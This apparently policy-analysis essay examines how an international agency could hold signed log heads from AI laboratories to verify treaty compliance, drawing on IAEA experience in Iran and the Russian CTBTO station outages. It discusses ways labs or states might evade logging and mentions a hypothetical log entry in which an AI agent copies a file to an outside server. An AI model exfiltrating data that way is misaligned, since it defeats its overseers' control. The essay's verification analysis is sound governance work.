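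*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a host government could reasonably be expected to detect violations on its territory sooner than an international verifier. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that the major AI projects of the future will involve the state. In that case, the laboratory and its government are nearly the same party, so the government is badly placed to tell other countries about a breach.

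Volunteers have been good at noticing and publishing faults on the web. But they may not last, since some current witnesses operate on a best-effort basis. Certificate logs offer little guidance on keeping records for twenty years, because certificates expire quickly and operators then retire the logs. Parties to an AI treaty might need the record for a dispute about a model trained a decade earlier.

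### Disputes that a signature can settle

The holder's reputation matters less for a log head than for most evidence. When two heads conflict, both carry the laboratory's signature, so it makes no difference whether a rival government, a hobbyist or an agency presents them. The laboratory could claim that someone stole its signing key, but it would have to explain why it didn't report the theft.

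Other disputes, such as those over dates, still depend on the holder's word. A standard head does not include the time, so the date comes from whoever received it. A hostile holder could record a false date to make an entry look as if it had been invented later. Receipts remove most of this danger. If the holder returns a signed receipt with the time as soon as a head arrives, the laboratory can use it to disprove any different date the holder claims afterwards.

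A missing head is harder to deal with. If no head is recorded one day, the holder may say the laboratory never sent one, while the laboratory says the holder refused to sign for it, and there is no signature to examine. A neutral holder would help, and so would a second holder that received the same head.

In twenty years, somebody may be able to break the signature scheme that the laboratory used in 2026 and forge a head with any root hash they like. The signature would then prove nothing, and people would have to trust the archive's account of what it received. A custodian can prevent this by hashing its old heads into a new tree and signing the result with a newer scheme before the old one fails. If it acts too late, the archive is only as trustworthy as the institution that runs it, and an agency with a long public history would have an advantage over a secret government archive.

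### No stake in the laboratory

Advocates of an agency could argue that it has no stake in a lab's success. A government that discovers a breach by its leading AI company may not report it, because doing so could end the country's lead. The agency's staff have less reason to protect the company, but they depend on member states for money and access, so they are only partly independent.

An agency's independence matters most after somebody has found a mismatch. Contradictory log heads on the web have so far had innocent causes, and AI logs will presumably break by accident too. A home government would be tempted to blame real tampering on a disk fault, and a rival would be tempted to allege tampering when a disk had failed. An agency would have less reason to misrepresent the cause, and seeing faults at many laboratories would help its staff recognise ordinary ones.

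An agency could also help to show whether a government took part in a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using reporting duties to tell a company's violation from one its government supported. If the host government detects and reports the breach, the company looks responsible, but if the government says nothing, the government looks complicit. This only works if somebody else learns of the breach, because otherwise the government's silence would look the same as if nothing had happened. If the laboratory sends every head to its own government and to the agency at the same moment, both will know at once when a consistency proof fails. The agency can then wait for the period that the treaty allows and see whether the government reports the breach.

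A rival state could play this part as well, but its accusation of complicity would be worth less to other countries.

### A reference copy for other countries

An agency could give governments copies of each head that they all know to be identical, which would help the many that could not run their own verification programme. The benefit is limited because any ministry with a laptop could check the heads itself. The difficulty for a small country is getting them.

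Suppose *m* countries host monitored laboratories and *n* countries, including the hosts, take part in the agreement. If every host sends its heads directly to every other member, the members need *m*(*n* − 1) arrangements. If they use an agency, they need *m* arrangements to deposit heads and *n* to read them.

| Countries hosting laboratories (*m*) | Members (*n*) | Direct exchange | Through an agency |
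|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 | 42 | 24 |
| 10 | 22 | 210 | 32 |

The messages cost almost nothing to send, but each arrangement needs agreed keys, a schedule and a procedure for disputes. The countries with the laboratories may see no reason to negotiate an arrangement with every small state that asks.

The laboratories could instead post their heads on a public web page, but that would reveal the size and growth of their logs to everyone, which they may refuse to do. A web server can also show different heads to visitors from different countries, so members would still have to compare what they saw.

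A reference copy of the log heads gives a small state limited assurance, because checking whether the logged training runs were legal requires access to the entries and, in the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a secure facility that can repeat the laboratory's computations. Few small states could afford such a facility alone. An agency that only stored heads would therefore be a minor convenience to them, and it would be much more useful if it could also examine the entries.

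### Standing to report a mismatch

Anyone who finds two conflicting log heads can publish them, but a laboratory can ignore a volunteer's blog post, and a government can dismiss a rival's complaint as propaganda. A treaty could set up a procedure that requires the accused state to respond to the agency's report.

In the nuclear case, the IAEA checks compliance and states enforce it. When the agency finds apparent non-compliance, its main recourse is to report to the UN Security Council. An AI agency could divide the work the same way, but the United States and China, both likely subjects of its reports, can veto the Council's resolutions.

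Much of an agency's work would come before that stage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. The Verifier could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, demand that some computing clusters pause, or impose partial penalties. After a failed consistency proof, it might ask for the server's error records and a backup copy of the hashes, which would probably resolve most accidental faults. A volunteer could make that request but not take any of the later steps. A rival state could attempt all of them through diplomacy, but even a routine question from a rival can sound like an accusation.

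Rivals also have reasons not to report a mismatch. A government might save it for a trade negotiation, or stay silent because it had broken the same rule. An agency required to notify all members within a fixed time would not have this choice. The benefit depends on that requirement, because an agency that could report at its own discretion would face much the same temptations as a state.

### After a party leaves

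If a laboratory closes or a state withdraws from the agreement, any outside holder keeps the log heads it has already received. An international agency can offer a better chance that the archive will last and that other countries will be able to use it. The CTBTO's archive goes back about 30 years, even though its treaty has never come into force. Governments can collapse unexpectedly. The Soviet Union signed a missile treaty with the United States in 1987 and had ceased to exist by the end of 1991.

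Old heads are of little use without the entries, which stay behind in the country that left. They become useful again if somebody brings out an entry. Take the four-entry log again, in which entry three records that an agent copied a file to an outside server. Suppose an employee leaves with that entry and the two hashes of its inclusion proof. The agency can compute the root and compare it with the head it received years before. If they match, the entry was in the log when the laboratory signed that head, and the laboratory cannot plausibly call it a forgery. It doesn't have to cooperate for the check to work. (If the laboratory adds a random number to each record before hashing it, the employee would need to bring that too.)

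This would strengthen whistleblower programmes, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates as relatively simple and ready to use but of unclear effectiveness. A rival state that held the heads could do the same calculation, but giving it secrets would be spying. An employee who would never do that might be willing to go to an agency that their own government had joined. There is no evidence on how employees would behave, but this is one of the few cases where an agency could obtain evidence that a rival could not.

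### If two rivals hold each other's heads

Two rival states could obtain most of these benefits without an agency by sending each other their laboratories' log heads. Each has a strong motive to run the check every time, and the check takes little effort. The laboratory's signature makes the evidence credible even when an enemy presents it. Each state's intelligence service can also report activity outside the logs, and the state can respond directly with sanctions, export controls or its own withdrawal from the limits.

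Reciprocity also helps with the dispute about missing heads. If one side refuses to sign for heads and then complains that they never arrived, the other can do the same the next day, so neither gains much. An agency between them would add cost, staff and another place where secrets could leak.

Privacy is the main objection to this arrangement when there are only two parties, because a laboratory fears a rival more than any other holder. Cankaya and colleagues found that a hostile Verifier with raw hashes of model output could use one specialised chip to recover any meaningful passage shorter than seven tokens in under a month, unless the hashed data also included something unpredictable, such as a timestamp. Log heads largely avoid this problem because each covers the whole log, but they show how fast the log is growing. Both sides may accept this as a fair exchange if each reveals the same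 thing.

The arrangement works less well for other countries. Suppose both governments let their laboratories exceed the agreed limit. Each finds out from the other's log, but neither complains, because the other would answer in kind. Other countries see no reported problems, and because they hold no heads, they have no evidence of their own and no procedure for requesting it. A third country that had, for example, agreed not to build its own large models in return for the limits would be relying entirely on the two governments with the most to gain from a breach.

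Having governments keep the heads also becomes clumsy as more countries host laboratories. A laboratory in one country could send different heads to two foreign governments, which would discover it only if they compared the heads. Governments that distrust each other might not do so. An agency would give them a place to compare heads without dealing with each other.

The number of countries involved would depend on where the chips are. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, export controls that keep AI computing in few places reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial. If computing stays concentrated, direct exchange between governments could work for years. Harack and colleagues plan for a harder case, in which developers can train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. Verification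 would then have to reach small sites as well as large ones, probably in many more countries, and exchanges between pairs of governments would be much harder to maintain.

### What governments have asked for

Governments that want assurance about other countries' laboratories have the most to gain from a common agency, and in 2026 some of them began to ask for one. On 21 September, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to test their models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when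 AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds.

The version on the Finnish president's website has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, when the statement was still open for others to join. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

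A verification body might one day keep log heads, but the statement doesn't mention logs or records. It is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed it (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

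On 13 October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which draws on Reuters, says that the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a registry of significant security incidents. Keeping that registry is the closest any of these proposals comes to a custodian's job. Log heads would make the registry more reliable, because a laboratory that had deposited them could not quietly edit its account of an incident before reporting it. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

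In November, France led a second declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six governments (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. The signatories also plan a public repository of non-sensitive information about risk assessments, in a standard format so that models can be compared.

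The Paris text gives less support to a new agency than the September statement does. In the version the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The commitments are voluntary, and the French group CeSIA complained that they lacked means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). A law professor quoted by Global News made the same objection. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign.

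Smaller steps since then have not brought an agency closer. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to cooperate on AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* lists more dialogue on international governance among the areas they will explore, but no new institution. Later that month, countries at UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons agreed to keep talking until 2028. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains that the 128 countries in the convention behind those talks decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. Negotiators who tried to create an AI agency under the same rule could expect similar delays.

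Most of the governments that have asked for an institution are therefore not the ones with the leading laboratories. If they founded an agency alone, it would have few important logs to watch. But some of the American companies that the September statement did not reach signed in Paris. A company could voluntarily send its heads to such an agency without waiting for a treaty, if its own government did not object. The burden would be very small, and the record would start early, which matters because no head can show what a laboratory did to its log before the first deposit.

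## What access would the agency need in a monitored country, and what if it is refused?

A company that volunteers its log heads can stop sending them at any time. To reassure other governments, an agency would need rights that the monitored state had accepted in advance, and a plan in case the state later refused to honor them. Nuclear agencies have experience of both, including two cases in which a country's data stopped arriving just when outsiders most wanted to see it.

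### Four rights, from a signed head to a visit

| Right | What the agency can conclude with it | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Receive heads on a schedule | The log has only grown since the first deposit | Whether the laboratory wrote the record at the time or last week |
| Install and seal equipment | The log covers whatever passes the equipment, while the seals hold | Whether the laboratory left that activity out |
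| Demand the entries behind a head | What the laboratory recorded | Whether the recorded activity broke a rule |
| Visit, and compare the log with the machines | Whether the log accounts for the chips, electricity and stored models on site | Whether the entries are true |

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and a laboratory carries one out over ten days but logs it as a series of small, permitted jobs. An agency that only receives heads sees a log growing normally. If it also has a sealed power meter in the building, it sees the machines running at full load for ten days, which might mean a training run or heavy customer use. If it can also read the entries, it finds hundreds of small jobs that started one after another with the same person's approval, which is odd but not proof. A visit could settle the matter, because inspectors could look for the finished model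 in storage or repeat one of the jobs and compare the results. The heads already in the agency's files would stop the laboratory from rewriting the log to fit whatever the inspectors found.

The agency would need to send technicians back regularly after installing its equipment. In Iran, the IAEA had to service its monitoring equipment every three months. On that schedule, a state that allowed installation but refused return visits would be agreeing to only about three months of data.

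The agency can also use the heads it holds to identify exactly which entries it requested but did not receive. If a laboratory signed a head for 40,000 entries on 10 May and another for 52,000 on 20 May, its government can't deny that the 12,000 entries added between those dates exist, the way it usually could with other documents.

The heads also affect how much notice inspectors can give. Once the agency holds a head, a laboratory cannot change the entries it covers without detection, but with 24 hours' notice it can wipe a disk or move a rack of chips. The agency can therefore allow a week or two for lawyers to review requested entries, but it needs to visit the machines quickly.

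### What states have agreed to for nuclear material

Most countries accept IAEA inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a country's nuclear material. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member to have one, except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Iran's has been in force since 1974, and under it Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its board, Iran must send accounting reports on its material, supply design information about its facilities, and give inspectors access to check both. The equivalent for an AI agency would be log heads, log entries and visits at every declared data center.

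A comprehensive agreement works best at the sites a country has declared. Iraq hid a weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives it more information and lets it visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities until Iran applies the protocol. An AI agency would likewise need to find machines that have no registered log, as well as check the logs it knows about.

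The agency would also need early notice of new data centers, because a head provides no evidence about anything that happened before the first deposit. Under the IAEA's original rule, a state normally had to send the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The newer rule, called modified Code 3.1, requires a state to send it as soon as it decides to build. An AI agreement would need something like the newer rule. The operator would register a data center when it decided to build, and send the first head before anyone switched on the chips.

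Managed access is the usual compromise when a site contains secrets unrelated to the inspection. The host may cover equipment, turn off screens, or choose the route through the building, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The Additional Protocol allows this for commercial secrets as well as military ones. The test-ban treaty's protocol goes further for on-site inspections, letting the host declare restricted areas of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total.

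A laboratory could apply managed access to the log itself. It would split each entry into fields, such as the time, the number of chips, the person who approved the job and the code that ran. It would add a random number to each field, hash the fields separately, and combine these hashes into one hash for the entry. When an inspector asked for an entry, the laboratory would show the time and the number of chips and hand over only hashes for the rest. The inspector could still rebuild the entry's hash and check it against the head. The laboratory would have to adopt this format before making the first entry, because it can't split an entry it has already hashed whole.

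Under the test-ban treaty, the host state and the CTBTO set the practical terms for each monitoring station in a facility agreement, which typically covers building work, testing, maintenance and data transmission. A similar agreement for AI could be short if it covered only log heads. It would name the signing keys, the longest interval allowed between heads, and the time the laboratory has to explain a missing one.

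The CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022) also requires the organisation to verify in the "least intrusive manner possible" and request only the data it needs. A custodian bound by the same words would probably have to start with log heads and give a reason for requesting more, such as a failed consistency proof or log growth that the laboratory could not explain.

### Voluntary offers, and why they matter for the United States and China

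The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to accept safeguards, but all five have made voluntary offers. Each state lists civilian facilities it will open to inspection, and the IAEA chooses a few of them, since checking them all would use money it needs elsewhere. President Johnson announced the American offer in 1967, when countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The offer took effect in 1980. It excludes activities of direct significance to national security and lets the government take a facility off the list. China's offer followed at the end of the 1980s.

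These offers matter here because the two countries with the leading AI laboratories have always accepted IAEA inspections on these terms, and their diplomats could reasonably propose the same for AI. The American government would list some commercial data centers and leave out any that did defence work, and the agency could draw conclusions only about logs from the listed sites. A company could then move a forbidden training run to an unlisted site. The same gap hardly matters in the nuclear case, because the five states are allowed nuclear weapons anyway and nobody relies on the inspections to stop them. It would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, which would exist mainly to limit these two countries.

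The test-ban treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention are precedents for stricter terms, since neither has a separate category for great powers. The test-ban network includes stations in Russia, China and the United States. But the American law implementing the chemical convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, so equal terms may not hold when inspectors ask to enter a sensitive building.

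As a compromise, the agency's rights could vary by site. Every large data center, including classified ones, would deposit heads, but only listed sites would have to show entries or admit inspectors. A government may refuse to deposit heads even from its classified sites, since a head reveals how fast a log is growing. But depositing heads would reveal much less than admitting a foreign inspector, and it would give the agency a fixed record to ask about if a classified site later came under suspicion.

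### The recordings that Iran kept

The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA more monitoring in Iran than the safeguards agreement did, including surveillance of the workshops that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to drop its own commitments a year later. In a letter of 15 February 2021, reproduced by the IAEA (2021), Iran listed the "voluntary transparency measures" it would stop eight days later, including the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, objected that Code 3.1 was a legal obligation. The IAEA (2021) reported that month that the safeguards agreement has no mechanism for suspending such provisions, but Iran stopped applying the code anyway.

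Two days before the deadline, Grossi reached a compromise in Tehran. In a joint statement, the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation agreed to continue the safeguards agreement in full and to cover the rest of the monitoring under a "temporary bilateral technical understanding". The equipment would keep recording, but the recordings would stay in Iran. In May, the IAEA (2021) announced that storage would continue for another month, to 24 June. A year later, the IAEA (2022) reported that the data were still stored under seal in Iran and that its technicians could still service the equipment.

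If the deal was revived, inspectors were meant to go through the recordings and fill in the gap. But in June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the agency's equipment and destroyed data. In a statement that Crisis Group quotes, Grossi told the agency's board that Iran's failure to answer requests for access to the equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge.

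In June 2022 Iran decided to remove all the extra equipment. According to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, this included 27 cameras that had monitored centrifuge production, uranium mines and storage sites. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that Grossi gave Iran three to four weeks to restore the monitoring and said that failure would be a "fatal blow" to the deal. Iran did not restore it in time. The IAEA concluded in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it could never restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water (which some reactors use) and uranium ore concentrate.

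### What the IAEA can no longer establish in Iran

The ordinary inspections under the safeguards agreement continued until June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA halted its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including damaged ones. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted a resolution demanding regular reports on Iran's uranium.

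By then inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to Grossi's statement to the board, which the IAEA (2025) published the day before. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped their work again. Since then inspectors have inspected only the Bushehr power plant.

The agency knows a good deal about the position on the day the first attacks began. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% that weapons use. Inspectors should normally check material of that kind every month. About the time since, the IAEA reported in June 2026 that it could not give:

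- the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium;
- the number of centrifuges Iran has, or whether it is still making them;
- any confirmation that Iran has stopped enriching uranium;
- any confirmation that Iran is not reprocessing spent fuel, which can yield plutonium, at three research sites;
- the precise location of Iran's fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

Iran told the agency about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to examine it the following day.

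The IAEA has used commercial satellite images in the meantime. They showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Iran says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the American president threatens more attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Russia and China back Iran on this. The United States, France, Germany and Britain say no state can suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally, according to Israel National News' *Iran's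 enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

### The Russian stations that stopped transmitting

On 8 August 2019 an explosion during a rocket engine test near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company Rosatom. Two days later Dubna and Kirov, the nearest CTBTO stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, stopped sending data. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation in which any plume from the explosion would have reached the two stations on 10 and 11 August, according to Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019).

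The CTBTO contacted the stations immediately, according to *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019). A CTBTO spokeswoman told The Independent that Russian officials blamed "communication and network issues". Zerbo made the outage public on Twitter on 18 August, eight days after it began. Two days later the organisation confirmed that at least one station was transmitting again. *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (Reuters, 2019) reported that four had gone silent. Russia hosts seven stations of this type, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), so more than half had stopped transmitting.

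Many analysts suspected that Russia had cut the data on purpose. Anne Pellegrino, of the James Martin Center in California, told DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that Russia presumably did not want others to learn about a release of radiation. The timing fits her explanation well, but a University of Vienna (2019) timeline also lists Bilibino among the silent stations, and it is in the far north-east of Russia, thousands of kilometres from the explosion. A shared network fault or an order to switch off more than the two obvious stations could explain its silence.

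The CTBTO asked the operators what was wrong, published what it knew and waited for the data, without accusing anyone. It could hardly have done more, since its treaty is not in force and it had no right to send inspectors. It also had other evidence. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist quoted by Dawn, thought the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data.

### What a head held abroad would have added

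Suppose a laboratory has sent the agency a head every minute, and its government orders it to stop on 1 March. The government cannot take back what the agency already has. The last head gives the size of the log, say 52,000 entries, and the agency knows to the minute when the heads stopped. It also knows that the silence is a breach, because the laboratory had declared how often it would send heads.

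On 1 September the government relents and the laboratory submits a head for 90,000 entries with a valid consistency proof. The first 52,000 entries have not changed, so an inspector could still check any entry from before March. The agency can't tell whether the laboratory wrote the other 38,000 week by week or all of them in August. The 184-day gap leaves 264,960 heads missing, and the laboratory has had six months in which it could invent a record, instead of about a minute. The IAEA is in a similar position in Iran. Before the attacks, its inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and they cannot say what has happened to it since.

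A head held abroad would improve on the 2021 compromise in Iran in one respect. If a laboratory had to keep its entries at home during a dispute but went on sending heads, it could not replace the entries without being detected when inspectors returned. The IAEA relied on physical seals for this, and a host state has plenty of time to tamper with a seal. Neither a seal nor a head can recover lost data, so after an accident like the one at Karaj, the agency would know how many entries had disappeared but not what they contained.

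The laboratory could guard against such losses by depositing the entries abroad in encrypted form and keeping the key. An accident on its premises would then not destroy the entries, and the laboratory could still refuse access by withholding the key. This is affordable for text records but probably not for model weights. It would also expose the entries if somebody stole the key or broke the encryption years later.

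The Russian case is less encouraging, because instruments in a neighbouring country can detect drifting radioactive particles but not a training run. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, and the electricity company may know how much power the building uses, but this evidence would show only that the machines were busy.

A state could also avoid a gap by keeping the registered log running with routine work while the forbidden run took place on machines the agency did not know about. The IAEA had never visited the Isfahan plant when the attacks began, which shows that an agency can lose track of a site before it has any record of it. An agency that looked mainly for gaps in the log could miss the forbidden run.

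### What the agency could do about a refusal

The mildest response to a gap in the log heads is to follow a fixed timetable. Judging by the CTBTO, whose links were down for the equivalent of 12 days in 2025, most gaps will be faults. The agency could therefore contact the laboratory within the hour and ask its government to explain within 48 hours, the limit that the test-ban treaty sets for clarifications. If it then notified all members after, say, three days, it would be acting five days sooner than the CTBTO did with its public statement in 2019. The timetable would also make these notices routine. An agency that decides case by case when to publish will face pressure each time.

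If the explanation doesn't come, the agreement can treat the refusal itself as a breach. The IAEA's board used this approach with Iran. Under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, it needed to find only that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", without finding that Iran had diverted uranium. An AI treaty could include a similar clause for logs. If the agency reported that it could not verify the laboratory's record after a given date, the state would be in breach whatever the laboratory had been doing. Without such a clause, a state could benefit from refusing, because it would have destroyed the evidence of anything worse.

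Iran also shows how slow and weak this response can be. It suspended cooperation in July 2025, and the board voted to report it to the UN Security Council 14 months later, in September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against, and either can veto any action by the Council. After the board referred Iran in 2006, the Council imposed sanctions when Iran ignored its first demands. A referral can therefore have consequences if the great powers agree, but they are unlikely to agree when one of them is the state that refused access.

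Other responses would not depend on the Council. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI, includes a draft treaty. Under its article *Chip Use Verification*, inspectors, cameras and power measurements would continuously monitor declared computing clusters. If the agency decided that it could not verify how a cluster was being used, the operator would have to power it off, and inspectors would confirm that it stayed off.

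Under this rule, a state can't gain computing time by obstructing the agency. But a government that has expelled the inspectors is unlikely to turn off its data centers just because the treaty requires it. The rule would work better against a company that was stalling than against a state that had decided to refuse access.

The same draft provides for challenge inspections, in the article *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*. A majority of the treaty's executive council could send inspectors to a suspected site, and the host would have to admit them within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Twenty visits would cover only a small share of the sites in a country with hundreds of data centers, so the agency would need a way to choose among them. It could sensibly start with sites whose logs had stopped updating or had started growing much faster than their operators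 declared. The inspectors would also need the approval of the inspected country, which would let a reluctant host cause delays.

Members could respond to a refusal by withholding benefits from the state. The test-ban treaty forbids the organisation to deprive a state of its membership, but once in force it would let the members suspend a state's rights. In an AI agreement that relayed log heads to everyone, a state that stopped sending its own could lose its copies of other countries' heads. This would probably matter to the United States and China, since each would have joined largely to watch the other. It would matter little to a country with one monitored data center and little interest in other countries' logs.

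The agency could also accept a temporary arrangement in the hope that politics would improve, as Grossi did in 2021. That was a reasonable bet, and the recordings might have been useful if the nuclear deal had been revived within a few months. But the extensions had no firm end, and the IAEA's confidence fell while it waited. A custodian that accepts temporary local storage should set an end date in advance and insist on receiving log heads throughout.

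Some refusals have a legitimate reason. Iran says that safe access to the bombed facilities is "materially impossible", and the IAEA accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Inspectors can't enter a data center that is on fire or under attack, and a government at war may not want foreigners to photograph the damage. An AI agreement should therefore set out in advance how inspections resume at a damaged site, which the Cairo agreement tried to do for Iran after the attacks. The Iranian news site Tabnak published, in Persian, what it describes as the full text of the IAEA's November report, in which Grossi tells the Security Council that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help solve the practical problems.

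But danger to inspectors justifies refusing only the visits. The IAEA also asked Iran for a written report on the damaged facilities and their uranium. Iran could have sent one without letting anyone in, but did not. An AI agreement could likewise separate the duty to admit inspectors from the duty to report. A laboratory that had lost its building might be unable to receive visitors for a year, but if any copy of the log survived, an engineer with the signing key could still send a head from a laptop.

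## Could the country that hosts the agency get at its records?

A laboratory that deposits its log heads with an agency puts them within reach of another government, because the country that hosts the agency's computers has police, courts and intelligence services. International bodies have long dealt with this through agreements that forbid the host country to access or interfere with their files. These agreements offer less protection against other governments and the companies that supply an agency's computers.

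### What Austria has promised

Austria hosts both the IAEA and the CTBTO. Its agreement with the IAEA, which has been in force since 1958 and appears in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959), makes the headquarters inviolable. No Austrian official may enter on duty, and no court may serve papers there, without the Director General's consent. Three more sections protect what the agency owns, wherever it is:

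- Section 19 gives the agency and its property immunity from "every form of legal process", such as lawsuits and court orders, unless the agency waives it.
- Section 20 protects the property from search, requisition and confiscation.
- Section 21 makes the archives inviolable.

An Austrian judge who wanted a log head as evidence in a lawsuit against a laboratory would have to ask the agency for it, and the agency could refuse.

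Austria's agreement with the CTBTO also predates the euro, but it is better suited to computers. The *Agreement Between the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (2025), published by the CTBTO, protects "computer-based communications" from interception and gives the organisation the right to encrypt. The CTBTO may buy equipment from any source and lease its own communication links without using an Austrian network. It may also run storage sites outside its headquarters, and a further agreement with Austria can give those sites the same protection.

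Austrian law otherwise applies inside both headquarters, but each organisation can issue regulations for its own premises that override it. If Austria disputes a regulation, the regulation stands until the dispute is settled. A custodian could use this power to set rules on who may read the log heads, and a later Austrian law on access to data would not override those rules inside its headquarters.

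The 1958 agreement defines archives as including records, correspondence, films and sound recordings "belonging to or held by" the agency. The words "held by" matter because a log head signed by a laboratory arguably belongs to the laboratory, even when the agency holds it. A database would probably count as a record, but a new agreement should name log heads, hashes, backups and cryptographic keys to remove doubt.

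### Who else has to respect the archives

A headquarters agreement binds only the host country. The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the Agency* (1967) offers similar protection in other member states, but it binds only those that formally accept it. Sections 3 to 5 repeat the immunity from legal process and search and the inviolability of the archives. Members can attach reservations when they accept the agreement, and can withdraw later.

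If a member and the agency disagree about the rules and can't settle it another way, they ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, which both must accept as decisive. This may deter a government that cares about its reputation. But a government can copy a disk in an afternoon, and somebody would have read the copy long before the Court gave its opinion.

The CTBTO's position outside Austria is less settled. According to a commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, the test-ban treaty provides for whatever immunities the organisation needs for its work in every member state, but leaves the details to separate agreements. The treaty is also not in force.

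Renting storage from a commercial cloud company can expose the records to another government. Suppose the agency uses an American company whose machines are in Vienna. Under the IAEA's rules, which protect its property "wherever located and by whomsoever held", Austria could not seize the disks from the company. But the American government could order the company to hand over the records, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, covers data that providers under American jurisdiction control, even if they store it abroad. The agency could object that its archives are inviolable, but only if the United States had accepted that rule for this agency and somebody had told the agency about the order.

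In a country that has made no agreement with the agency, the files would have roughly the protection of any other foreign customer's.

### The payment records that SWIFT kept in America

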